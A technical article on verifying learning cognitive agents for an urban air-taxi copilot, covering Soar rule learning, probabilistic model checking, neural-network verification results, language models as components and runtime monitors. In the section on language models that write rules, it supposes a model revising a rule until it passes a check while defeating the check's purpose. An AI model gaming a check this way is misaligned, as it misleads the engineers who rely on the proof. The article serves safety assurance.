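- G (e < 5 → not warn)

A counterexample to the first would require e ≥ 15 and e < θ while θ ≤ 15, and a counterexample to the second would require e < 5 and e ≥ θ while θ ≥ 5. Both are impossible, so two queries cover every threshold in the range, even if θ is a real number. If the learner could raise θ to 16, the solver would return the counterexample e = 15 and θ = 16, which includes the faulty threshold.

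The same method helps find a safe range. Suppose the pilot needs four seconds' notice before the error becomes dangerous, and the error grows by at most one unit per second. A warning at θ leaves at least 15 − θ seconds, so the requirement holds only for θ ≤ 11. The engineer can lower the upper limit to 11 and add a line to the learner that resets any higher value to 11. The proof then depends on this line, so the model must include it.

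An unknown constant keeps its value for the whole run, but a learner may change the value partway through. That change can make the agent fail even when every constant value is safe. Suppose the agent warns only when the error crosses a threshold θ, meaning that the previous error was below θ and the current one is not. For any constant θ in the range, an error that climbs from 0 to 15 in single units produces exactly one warning. Now suppose the error is 7 and θ is 8. At the next step, the error rises to 8 and the learner lowers θ to 7. The previous error, 7, is not below the new θ, so the agent doesn't warn at that step or as the error climbs to 15.

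To cover learning in flight, the verifier has to let θ take any permitted value at every step. Some counterexamples may then contain jumps in θ that the real learner never makes. The verifier can exclude these jumps by limiting how much θ changes per step, provided the learner obeys the same limit. In this example, a limit of one unit would not help because the threshold moved by only one unit.

### The copilot that learned when to warn

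The NASA-funded project behind the urban copilot tried having its agent learn this kind of number. Davis writes in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the agent learned its pilot's preferred threshold for an early warning about a sensor, and that the team proved that the resulting system met each requirement. She does not specify whether the proofs covered every threshold the agent could learn or only the one it had learned. If they covered only the learned threshold, this would be another example of learning first and verifying afterwards, and the system would have to be checked again for each new pilot.

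Soar's publications page lists three papers that followed: *Assuring Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous System* by Narayan and colleagues in 2023, and in 2025 a journal article and a conference paper by Ganeriwala and colleagues. The conference paper, *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, extends the learning to all three sensors. It divides each sensor's error into four ranges. The agent never warns in the normal range, always warns in the safety range, and learns whether the pilot wants warnings in the two ranges between them, levels 1 and 2. The display shows the pilot what the agent has learned, marking a level red if the agent will warn and green if it won't.

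The formal contracts require the agent to judge a sensor reliable in the normal range and unreliable in the safety range. Ganeriwala and colleagues left the learning algorithm out of this model, which is sensible for safety because anything that follows from the contracts holds for every algorithm that satisfies them. But the proofs don't show that the agent learns the right thing, because the model doesn't represent the intended effect of learning: a warning should become more likely after the pilot accepts one and less likely after the pilot rejects one.

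The agent's learning has been tested only in simulation. The team introduced random sensor errors, and a scripted pilot gave the agent a reward of +1 when its decision matched the script and −1 when it didn't. They conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences, but the published details are hard to reconcile. The script specified warnings from error level 2 upwards, but the paper's table of preferences has a different pattern for each of the three sensors, and none matches the script. The agent's score for warning at low errors was 0.95 for the inertial unit, although both the script and the table specify no warning there. The paper gives no error rate for the agent's decisions that could settle whether it learned the preferences.

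The table also contains an odd preference for GPS: warn at level 1 but not at level 2. A pilot with a single threshold could not have this preference. The agent learns a separate choice for each of two levels and three sensors, so it can learn 2⁶ = 64 warning policies. Only 3³ = 27 of these are possible with one threshold per sensor. Under each of the other 37, the agent warns about a smaller error in some sensor but not about a larger error in the same sensor. If engineers don't want such policies, they can have the agent learn a threshold for each sensor, or require that a warning at level 1 implies a warning at level 2.

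In the trials, the scripted pilot also rewarded or punished the agent for staying silent, but in a flight, a real pilot can accept or reject only a warning that appears on the display. So once the agent has learned not to warn at level 2, it receives almost no evidence that this was a mistake, except when it tries a warning at random.

### Rechecking after every change

If nobody can bound the learning in advance, the only way to keep a proof up to date is to repeat the check after each change. Soar would have to hold back each new rule until the check passed, which it doesn't currently do. The total checking time depends on how often the agent learns. If each check took 79 minutes, like the slowest one on the satellite agents, eight learned rules would need ten and a half hours and 1,263 would need 69 days. Rechecking between flights is therefore feasible for an agent that learns a few general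 rules. Repeating the check does not update the evidence from earlier test flights, which came from the old rule set.

Incremental checking can save much of this work when the old proof used induction. Suppose the verifier has shown that no step can raise the throttle above 1.0, and the copilot then learns a rule that adds 0.2 whenever the throttle is below 0.85. The solver looks for a throttle value t with t < 0.85 and t + 0.2 > 1, without examining the old rules again. It finds 0.82, so the new rule fails. If the rule applied only below 0.8, no such value would exist, and the old proof would extend to the new rule set. Because Soar fires matching rules in parallel, the query also has to include any old rule that can change the throttle in the same step. Under Jensen's theorem about GOAL agents, adding an action similarly requires only one new proof.

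Rules that only block an operator need verification too, because in Soar removing a choice can cause new behaviour. If a learned rule prohibits "warn the pilot", the agent selects the next best operator. That may be "continue monitoring", in which case a requirement that used to hold fails.

Verification can also take place during learning. *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods* (Raviv, Gerber and colleagues, 2023) uses model checkers during reinforcement learning to evaluate the agent's current policy and improve it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a research agenda in which verification continues throughout learning and adapts as the agent meets new situations. Both papers concern reinforcement learning in general, so a Soar agent would still need a correct translation first.

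### How often the worse choice wins

In Soar, reinforcement learning adjusts numeric preferences, which estimate the reward an operator will bring. After a decision, the agent moves the estimate q towards the reward r that followed. If there are no later rewards to consider, the new estimate is q + α(r − q), where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, three successive rewards of 1 raise an estimate of 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. The estimates affect the agent's choice only if the other preferences leave more than one operator to choose from.

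An agent that always took the operator with the highest number would never find out whether another had become better. It therefore often selects at random, with better odds for higher numbers. One common formula, which the 2025 copilot also used, is the Boltzmann distribution, or softmax:

P(i) = e^(qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice of operator is. At a high temperature, the agent is almost equally likely to choose any operator, and at a low one, it nearly always chooses the best.

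Suppose "warn the pilot" has a preference of 1 and "switch without warning" has a preference of 0. At temperature 1, the agent switches without warning with probability 1/(e + 1), or 27%. The probability that it does so at least once in ten independent decisions is 1 − 0.731¹⁰, or about 96%. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the probability for a single decision to 0.0045%, but over 10,000 decisions the agent would still have a 36% chance of switching without warning at least once.

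More training doesn't solve the problem either. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, as in the 2025 copilot, estimates that start at 0 stay in that range, so two operators' estimates can differ by at most 2. Even with that gap, a fully trained agent at temperature 1 would pick the worse operator 12% of the time.

Learning from punishment also cannot ensure that something never happens, because the agent has to do it once before being punished for it. Suppose each warning earns 1 and each switch without warning earns −1, with α = 0.5 and the same starting preferences. Neither preference changes until the agent first switches without warning, so the probability that this happens within ten decisions is still 0.96. The punishment only reduces the expected number of such switches, from 2.7 to about 2.0.

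An ordinary model checker ignores these probabilities. If the model lets the agent choose freely among the operators, the checker finds the run in which the agent switches without warning and rejects the property, whatever the numeric preferences are. But a property that holds under free choice also holds for every set of numeric preferences, so the verifier never has to repeat the check when the agent adjusts them. This is a good reason to try the free-choice model before a probabilistic one.

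### From Soar to PRISM

Some requirements allow a small risk, such as the agent giving an unnecessary warning on at most 1% of flights. Checking them requires a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM. In its simplest kind of model, a Markov chain, each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. In a Markov decision process, some states also offer a choice between actions, each with its own probabilities. For a chain, the query P=? [F bad] returns the probability that something bad ever happens. For a decision process, PRISM computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all ways of making the choices.

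*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) automatically compiles a belief-desire-intention agent into a PRISM model. Each state consists of the agent's beliefs, the latest changes to them, and its position in each plan. The programmer supplies the probabilities for what the sensors report and whether actions succeed, and the average delay before the agent learns an action's outcome. The agent can query the model while it runs to compare the likely consequences of its available plans.

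Izzo and colleagues prove that the result is a Markov chain if all plans have different triggering conditions, and otherwise a decision process. The condition for a Markov chain seems too weak, because a triggering condition combines an event with a context, and two different contexts can hold at the same time. For example, one plan might respond to a GPS failure above 100 feet and another to a GPS failure during landing. If GPS fails at 200 feet on approach, both plans apply and the agent has to choose. The theorem needs the stronger assumption that no event can trigger two plans at once.

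*Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models* (Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues, 2026, listed on Soar's publications page) presents a translation framework for Soar. The GPS decision shows the advantage of such a translation. The translation for nuXmv puts the operators in a fixed order, so the first is always chosen. A PRISM model can instead contain a transition from Mismatch to Warned with probability 0.731 and one to Switched with probability 0.269, and PRISM can compute the figure of 0.96 for ten decisions. If the programmer has declared the two operators equally good, each transition gets 0.5, and the model includes the dangerous run that the nuXmv translation omits.

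If these probabilities are constants, the model describes the agent at only one moment of its learning. To model how the preferences change, the verifier has to make each numeric preference a variable. The 2025 copilot has twelve such preferences, two for each level of each sensor. Even if the verifier rounds each to one of eleven values, there are 11¹² combinations, about 3 × 10¹², before the model includes anything about the aircraft. The model would also need a probability for each of the pilot's answers.

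In simple cases, the verifier can solve the calculation once as a formula instead of repeating it. If p is the probability of the worse choice, the probability of at least one such choice in ten independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. To keep this below 1%, p must be at most 0.001, so the gap between the two preferences must be at least 6.9 times the temperature. After each learning step, the agent only has to compare this gap with 6.9 times the temperature. For preferences of 1 and 0, the temperature must be below 0.145.

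For larger models, the verifier can give each probability a range. PRISM has supported such uncertain models since version 4.8, released in July 2023. Suppose the learner keeps the preference gap between 1 and 3 at temperature 1. The probability of the worse choice then lies between 0.047 and 0.269 at each decision, and the probability of at least one worse choice in ten decisions lies between 0.38 and 0.96, even if the preferences change along the way. The second range is wide because the learner has so much freedom. Estimating the ranges from observation instead may require a lot of data. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the uncertainty in different parts of a system as independent.

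ACT-R agents can also learn by storing past situations and retrieving similar ones. Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues derive Markov models from an ACT-R model that learns this way, in order to model people who control machines. They start from ACT-R because data from human subjects are often too limited to build a reliable Markov model directly. The same approach might provide the pilot's part of a copilot model.

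### Prohibitions that learning cannot outweigh

Soar also has symbolic preferences, including one that prohibits an operator altogether. A fixed rule can use it to prohibit "switch sensor" when the sensors disagree and the pilot has not agreed to a change. Soar's seven-step selection process removes prohibited operators before it considers numeric preferences, so the probability of selecting one is zero at every temperature and after any amount of reinforcement learning. Similarly, the 2025 copilot's behaviour in the normal and safety ranges does not depend on what it has learned.

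A prohibition is harder to enforce if the agent also learns rules. A learned rule might write the new sensor directly to the output, bypassing the operator that the fixed rule prohibits. It might also write "the pilot has agreed" into working memory, after which the prohibition would no longer apply. To prevent this, an engineer can list the protected items, here the active sensor and the pilot's answer, and reject every learned rule whose actions change one of them. This check needs only the new rule's text and takes a fraction of a second.

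With that filter in place, a single proof can cover any number of learned rules. The verifier models the fixed rules exactly and lets all unprotected variables take any value at any step, so the checker explores every effect the learned rules could have. If the agent never switches sensors without the pilot's consent in this model, it never does so in flight, as long as the filter works and the translation is correct.

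Liveness properties can't be proved with such a loose model, because arbitrary rules could keep the agent busy forever. The actual agent could also fail to act. If a learned rule requires an operator that a fixed rule prohibits, Soar registers an impasse, and the copilot may do nothing while the sensor error grows. A designer therefore also needs a fixed fallback, such as a separate program that issues a warning if the agent has not acted for a set time.

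Verification of rules that Soar learns during operation is less advanced than verification of learned thresholds. Neogi and colleagues studied this kind of rule learning, called chunking, in 2021 for an agent that handles contingencies on unmanned aircraft. According to the 2025 copilot paper, their study did not evaluate how the agent works with a human or deals with several failed sensors. The copilot learns only preferences, so neither project proves that a human-machine team stays safe while its agent adds rules in flight.

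## Neural networks and language models inside a verified agent

Suppose the copilot has a rule that recommends aborting the landing whenever it believes the landing pad is blocked, and a model checker has proved that the agent always follows this rule. A neural network classifies the pad in the camera image as clear, although a damaged vehicle is standing on it. The agent continues the landing without breaking any rule. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover the network's error, which endangers the aircraft.

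A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters so that the formula's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. In a cognitive agent, a network can supply beliefs, such as "the pad is clear", and propose actions. Language models, which are large networks that produce text, are a natural choice for proposing actions.

### Why networks resist the methods used for rules

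*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why neural networks are hard to analyse: their size, the lack of a specification, and their sensitivity to small changes in the input. Its example is TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image.

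A verifier can shrink a rule-based agent's state space by splitting each numeric variable's range at the constants in the rules, which leaves three regions for a throttle. A neural network has no short list of such constants. TaxiNet, for example, takes images of 360 × 200 pixels, according to the slides for Păsăreanu's talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. With three colour values per pixel, each image has 216,000 inputs. If each input can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits.

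The deeper problem is the lack of a specification. "The throttle never exceeds 1.0" is a formula about one variable, whereas "this image shows a runway" would have to be a formula about 216,000 colour values that is true of runways in rain, at dusk and under skid marks, and false of motorways. Nobody knows how to write that formula, so engineers train a network on labelled images instead. The labels specify the correct output for those images but not for any others.

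### What a robustness proof states

Verifiers often prove a narrower property that they can write down. Take an image x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class c. The network is robust at x₀ with tolerance δ if

score_c(x) > score_j(x) for every other class j and every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ δ for all i

where i runs over the colour values. With a tolerance of 1/255, each colour value may go up or down by one step. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so one proof can cover up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images. No test could try them all. Yet there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images of this size, and a photograph of the same vehicle taken from a metre further left is almost certainly outside the proof.

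To prove robustness, a tool computes a set that contains every output the network could produce. Several tools use zonotopes for this. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of all points c + Ge, where c is a centre, G is a matrix, and each entry of e lies between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, written as x = 0.5 + 0.5e with e between −1 and 1. Two neurons each pass x on unchanged, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. A tool that records only the range of each neuron bounds the output between −1 and 1. A zonotope represents both neurons using the same e, so the terms cancel and the result is exactly 0.

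Many networks also contain neurons that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If z keeps the same sign over the whole set, the tool can continue without approximation. If z can have either sign, the tool has to enlarge the set a little to cover the bend in the function. A property that holds for the enlarged set also holds for the network. If the property fails for the enlarged set, the tool can split the problem into z ≥ 0 and z < 0 and check each case separately. Splitting on 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), although a good tool needs to check only a small fraction of them.

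### Network sizes in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

An annual competition measures the progress of these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest with 16 regular and nine additional problem sets. A tool called α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 regular track. This table gives its results on seven of the sets, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

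| Network's task | Parameters | What one proof covers | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | A region around one sentence's rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers about the aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image recognition with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | One image, 1/255 tolerance | 123 | 0 | 77 |
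| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | One image, several tolerances | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image recognition, 200 classes | 3.6 million | One image, small changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | One image, from one pixel to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 138 million parameters is less impressive than it looks, because the VGG-16 problems reused in the 2025 competition date from 2022 and some of them change only a single pixel. The transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems undecided. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain more complicated functions than max(0, z). The designers had cut these transformers down to two or three layers to make the problems manageable.

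Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer problems. These may be correct, but the competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had removed the images for which they could find one. Verification tools do make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for α,β-CROWN. Many tools also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas the computer running the network rounds numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold when the network runs.

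Training a network for provability also involves a trade-off with accuracy. One network for small colour photographs classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the share proved robust fell to 60.3%, partly because the tool ran out of time on 14% of the images.

Direct verification works best for small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks read five numbers, so an engineer can state which advice is acceptable in which range. Early attempts at the resulting verification problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. If the copilot's network reads sensor differences, an engineer should try direct verification first. For a network that reads camera images, direct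 verification can show that slight noise will not change the answer, but someone still has to establish that the answer was right.

### The weakest assumption about perception

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore left TaxiNet out of the proof and computed what any network in its place would have to do to keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and may not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. TaxiNet estimates the distance and the angle, and a controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right.

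The model divides distance into three intervals (left, centre, right) and angle into three (pointing left, straight, right), which gives nine positions. With perfect estimates, the model checker found no way to violate the requirements. This first check separates faults in the controller from faults in perception. The researchers then allowed the estimates to take any value at any time. Under this assumption, the aircraft can leave the taxiway in M₁, the 99-state model of the controller and the aircraft.

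Let P be the safety requirement. The weakest assumption A is the one for which, whatever component N supplies the estimates, M₁ ∥ N satisfies P exactly when N satisfies A. It excludes every dangerous component and no safe one. An algorithm constructs it in four steps:

1. Combine M₁ with an automaton that enters an error state when P fails.
2. Hide every event that the assumption is not allowed to mention.
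3. Group the states that the same visible sequence can lead to. If a group contains the error state, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Allow all sequences that M₁ can never produce, and delete the error group. What remains is A.

For example, suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would exceed the permitted angle, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates, so the network can safely report any of them in this position: "right, pointing right", "right, straight" or "centre, pointing right". In the printed assumption, the aircraft can be in seven positions, which gives 63 pairs of a true position and an estimate. By my count, 39 of these pairs are acceptable, although only seven are correct estimates. This requirement is based on what the aircraft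 needs, and it is much easier for a network's developers to meet than perfect accuracy.

Proving that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption would bring back the original problem, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible. They propose using the assumption as a runtime monitor instead. The monitor uses only the network's estimates, because the true position is what the network is meant to estimate.

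| Possible estimates | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The number of states in the assumption is always two less than the number of positions on the grid, apparently because the monitor tracks the aircraft's position. In the model, the starting position and the commands determine where the aircraft is, so the monitor can work this out by following the commands. It intervenes when an estimate would trigger a command that is dangerous at that position. The guarantee therefore relies on the aircraft moving as the model predicts. If a crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways or it slides on a wet surface, the monitor may track the wrong position and approve a dangerous estimate.

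The monitor can also stop the aircraft too often. The researchers measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and used PRISM to calculate the probability that the network would violate the assumption during a journey. For both versions of the network tested, this probability approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. If the network had a 1% chance of violating the assumption at each step, the monitor would halt 63% of journeys within 100 steps.

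### Error rates in place of the network

A different kind of analysis uses the same measurements to calculate how often the network's errors lead to an accident. For each true position, engineers count how often the network gives each estimate. These frequencies become the transition probabilities of a Markov chain that also models the controller and the aircraft. The chain's size depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the number of parameters in the network.

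In a refinement described in Păsăreanu's slides, a program extracts rules from the network's internal activity that indicate when the network is likely to be wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass this check, and the model uses error rates measured only on those images. If too many images fail, the system hands control to the pilot. Another tool calculates confidence intervals for the error rates, because they are estimated from a limited number of images.

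A Markov chain of this kind can still be badly wrong if errors come in groups. Suppose the copilot's network misses a blocked landing pad in 1% of camera frames, and three consecutive misses create a hazard. The probability of missing the pad in three given frames depends on how the misses are correlated.

| How misses occur | Probability of three misses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
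| After a miss, the next frame is a miss half the time | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Always together | 0.01 × 1 × 1 | 10⁻² |

All three rows have a 1% miss rate, so a test on separate images could not distinguish them, yet their results differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The difference over a whole approach is smaller but still large. At ten frames a second for one minute, independent misses would produce three in a row on about 0.06% of approaches. If the network instead misses every frame on 1% of approaches and none on the others, the hazard occurs on 1% of approaches.

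The TaxiNet chain draws each estimate from probabilities that depend only on the current position. Two errors at the same position are therefore independent in the model, even if the same skid mark causes both. An engineer can correct this by adding the cause as a variable. Suppose the light is bad on 2% of approaches. In bad light the network misses each frame independently with probability 0.5, and in good light it misses none. The average miss rate is again 1%, and the probability of three misses is 0.02 × 0.5³, or 0.0025. To estimate such numbers, engineers need recordings of whole approaches in varied conditions, because single images do not show how long an error lasts.

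Error rates can also describe learned skills. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) divide a building into rooms and train a separate policy for leaving each room by each door. A planner then chooses which policy to use in each room, and must allow for the robot leaving by the wrong door. During training, a second network learns a simplified model of each room. The researchers derive a bound, valid with high probability, on how far success rates in this model differ from the real ones, and extend it to the whole journey.

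The planning problem grows with the number of rooms, not with their complexity. The same division would suit a cognitive agent whose plans call on learned skills. However, a long plan can be unreliable even when each skill is good. If every failure is final, a journey through ten rooms with a 95% success rate each has only about a 60% chance of success. Training also requires a simulator of each room, so the bound applies to the real building only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

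### A language model as a component

All the networks in the competition are far smaller than modern language models, and the transformer results suggest that size is not the only obstacle. One set of problems concerns language, and its designers propose using small verified networks to filter the text going into a larger system. They generated rewordings of medical queries and of questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model converted each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The filter had to give the same classification to every point in the smallest box containing a sentence's rewordings.

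Of the 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 418 and found a counterexample in the other 662, although the designers had trained the filters to be robust. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence. A new rewording can also fall outside the proved boxes, where the proofs do not apply. Nobody has verified the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

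Probabilistic checking suits language models better because they produce text one piece at a time, with a probability for each possible next piece. This process is a Markov chain, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies a probabilistic temporal logic to it. The check must be bounded because the number of possible texts multiplies with every piece. With ten candidates at each step, there are 100,000 texts of five pieces and 10²⁰ of twenty. An engineer can avoid most of this growth by restricting the answer to a short list, such as the names of the copilot's twelve operators. The result would still be a probability for one input text, and the copilot would receive a different text on every flight.

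### Language models that write rules

A language model poses much less of a problem if it writes a cognitive agent's rules before the flight. The verifier can then translate and check them just as it does rules that an agent has learned on the ground, and the filter for learned rules also works on them. When a check fails, an engineer can give the counterexample to the language model and ask for a correction. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* cites related earlier work, including a method that uses formal checks to guide repeated prompts.

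This loop makes weak properties more dangerous. A language model that keeps revising a rule until it passes may produce one that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. For example, the urban copilot's sensor property would allow a rule that switches sensors without asking once the pilot has agreed to an earlier switch. The risk increases if the language model also writes the properties. The same paper cites nl2spec, an interactive tool that translates ordinary language into temporal logic, but a person still has to check what the formulas mean.

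Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, is an example of software written by a language model. It was created over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It settled 3,108 problems in the regular track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results. In 1,161 cases it returned a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. The other 1,947 answers were claims of proof, which are much harder to confirm because the competition does not yet require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such a requirement as a long-term goal. A designer who wants to use a language model safely should give it tasks like finding counterexamples, where a simple program can check the answer.

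### Checking a proposal before acting on it

A language model can also propose actions during the flight, while verified rules determine whether the agent carries them out. Suppose the copilot has to find another landing site and the battery will last 12 minutes. The rules require a reserve of five minutes, a clear pad and the pilot's agreement. The language model first proposes pad B, which is nine minutes away. With the reserve, that would require 14 minutes of battery, so the agent rejects it. The model then proposes pad C, which is six minutes away and requires only 11. The agent believes that pad C is clear and the pilot agrees, so the aircraft diverts there.

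Let C(a) be the conditions that the rules set for an action a, and B the agent's beliefs. The verifier can prove

G (execute a → B C(a))

for every action a, whatever the language model proposes. To do this, the model checker treats the language model as a source of arbitrary proposals, just as Păsăreanu and colleagues treated TaxiNet as a source of arbitrary estimates. As with other proofs about beliefs, this does not establish the stronger property G (execute a → C(a)). If there is a vehicle on pad C that no sensor has reported, the proposal satisfies every rule and still leads the aircraft to a blocked pad.

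The check therefore removes the danger from proposals that break a rule, but not the danger from false beliefs. Suppose 5% of proposals break a rule and, independently, the agent's belief about the pad is wrong in 1% of cases. The check would then reduce the share of diversions that go wrong from about 6% to 1%. A language model that broke the rules half as often would not reduce that 1%, but a second camera might.

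The check is much weaker if the language model also supplies the beliefs that the rule tests. If the model misreads a radio message and concludes that pad C is clear, it may both propose pad C and supply the false belief that lets the proposal pass. At least the beliefs about conditions that matter for safety should come from another source, such as a sensor or the pilot.

When a plan has several steps, the agent should check each step's conditions again just before carrying it out. Pad C may be clear when the agent approves the plan but blocked six minutes later. The agent also needs a fallback in case the language model's proposals keep failing.

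### When a language model makes every decision

Some agents have no rules of their own, and a language model chooses every action. Parts of the method still apply to them.

| Step | What happens without readable rules |
|---|---|
| Translation | There are no rules to translate. The verifier can only model the agent as free to choose any action its interface permits. |
| Requirements | Requirements about inputs and actions carry over. Requirements about beliefs do not, because nothing in the network is defined as the belief that the pad is blocked. |
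| Environment and pilot | These models carry over unchanged. |
| Contracts | Engineers can state what the language model must guarantee, but they can only measure or monitor whether it does. |
| Learning | The manufacturer can freeze the network and its instructions, and must repeat the measurements after changing either. |
| Prohibitions | A separate program can block forbidden actions, and the verifier can prove that it does. |
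| Probabilities | Measured error rates can go into a Markov chain, with the same doubts about grouped errors and untested conditions. |

A language model can give convincing reasons for a decision when asked, but they may not describe the computation that produced it, so they cannot replace the missing beliefs. In a belief-desire-intention agent, by contrast, the belief that the checker examines is the same one that triggers the plan.

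For the GPS decision, a verifier could still prove that the agent never switches sensors without the pilot's consent, because a separate program can block every change the pilot has not approved. To guarantee that the pilot is warned whenever the sensors disagree, a separate program has to issue the warning itself, as with an agent that has learned rules. An engineer who adds a program for each requirement of this kind ends up building a small rule-based agent around the language model, and can verify that agent with the methods for rules.

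## Monitoring the agent in operation

Every proof about the copilot depends on assumptions about the translation, the environment and the pilot, and no check before take-off can guarantee that they will hold on a particular flight. A runtime monitor checks as many of them as it can during the flight. It reads the events of the run and reports when a property or an assumption fails. Since it follows one run instead of exploring all possible runs, state-space explosion hardly affects it. However, it reports a failure only after the failure has happened, so the report is useful only if there is still time to respond.

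### Three verdicts

Temporal properties describe endless runs, but a monitor has observed only the beginning of one. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, therefore uses three verdicts. The monitor reports "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. Later events cannot change a "satisfied" or "violated" verdict.

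The urban copilot's property (chosen sensor = nil) U (pilot agrees ∧ fault) becomes a monitor with one state per verdict. It starts in "undecided". If the pilot agrees while the agent is reporting a fault, it moves to "satisfied". If the chosen sensor gets a value before that, it moves to "violated". Otherwise it stays in "undecided", as it does until landing on a flight where GPS works throughout.

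| Property | Can the monitor report "satisfied"? | Can it report "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| G p: the throttle never exceeds 1.0 | Never | Yes, as soon as it does |
| F p: the agent eventually warns the pilot | Yes, at the warning | Never |
| p U q: the sensor stays unset until the pilot agrees to a change | Yes | Yes |
| G (p → F q): every warning eventually gets an answer | Never | Never |
| The same with a deadline of 10 seconds | Never | Yes, after 10 seconds without an answer |

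Even after an hour without a warning, the monitor cannot report that F p is violated, because the agent could still issue one. The monitor can never report that the fourth property is satisfied or violated, because every beginning of a run has continuations that satisfy it and others that don't. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. A real flight ends, so a program could report a missing warning after landing, but that is too late to help. A verifier who wants a monitor to enforce an "eventually" property has to add a deadline to the property.

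A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict earlier if it has a model of the system. In one of Bollig's examples, the system either recovers or fails, and does so only once, so a monitor that observes the recovery can immediately report that no failure will follow. This shortcut is unsuitable for checking the model's assumptions because it relies on them.

### Decisions and assumptions

A cognitive agent's decisions are easy to monitor because its beliefs and selected operators are in a memory that another program can read. The monitor can check that every change of sensor followed an agreed fault, including changes made by rules the agent learned after the proof. If it reports a violation of a proved property and the agent's rules haven't changed, one of the proof's assumptions must be false. If the assumptions about the environment and the pilot held on that flight, the error is probably in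 the translation.

Some assumptions about the environment and the pilot are just as easy to check. A clock can establish whether the pilot answered within k steps. Others refer to quantities that the aircraft can only estimate. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, discuss an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline with sonar. Their proof that it neither loses the pipeline nor hits an obstacle depends on six assumptions:

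- A1: The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- A2: It moves as the model predicts.
- A3: Its estimate of the distance to an obstacle has a bounded error.
- A4: Its estimates of the distance and heading to the pipeline have bounded errors.
- A5: It never misses an obstacle.
- A6: It never reports an obstacle that isn't there.

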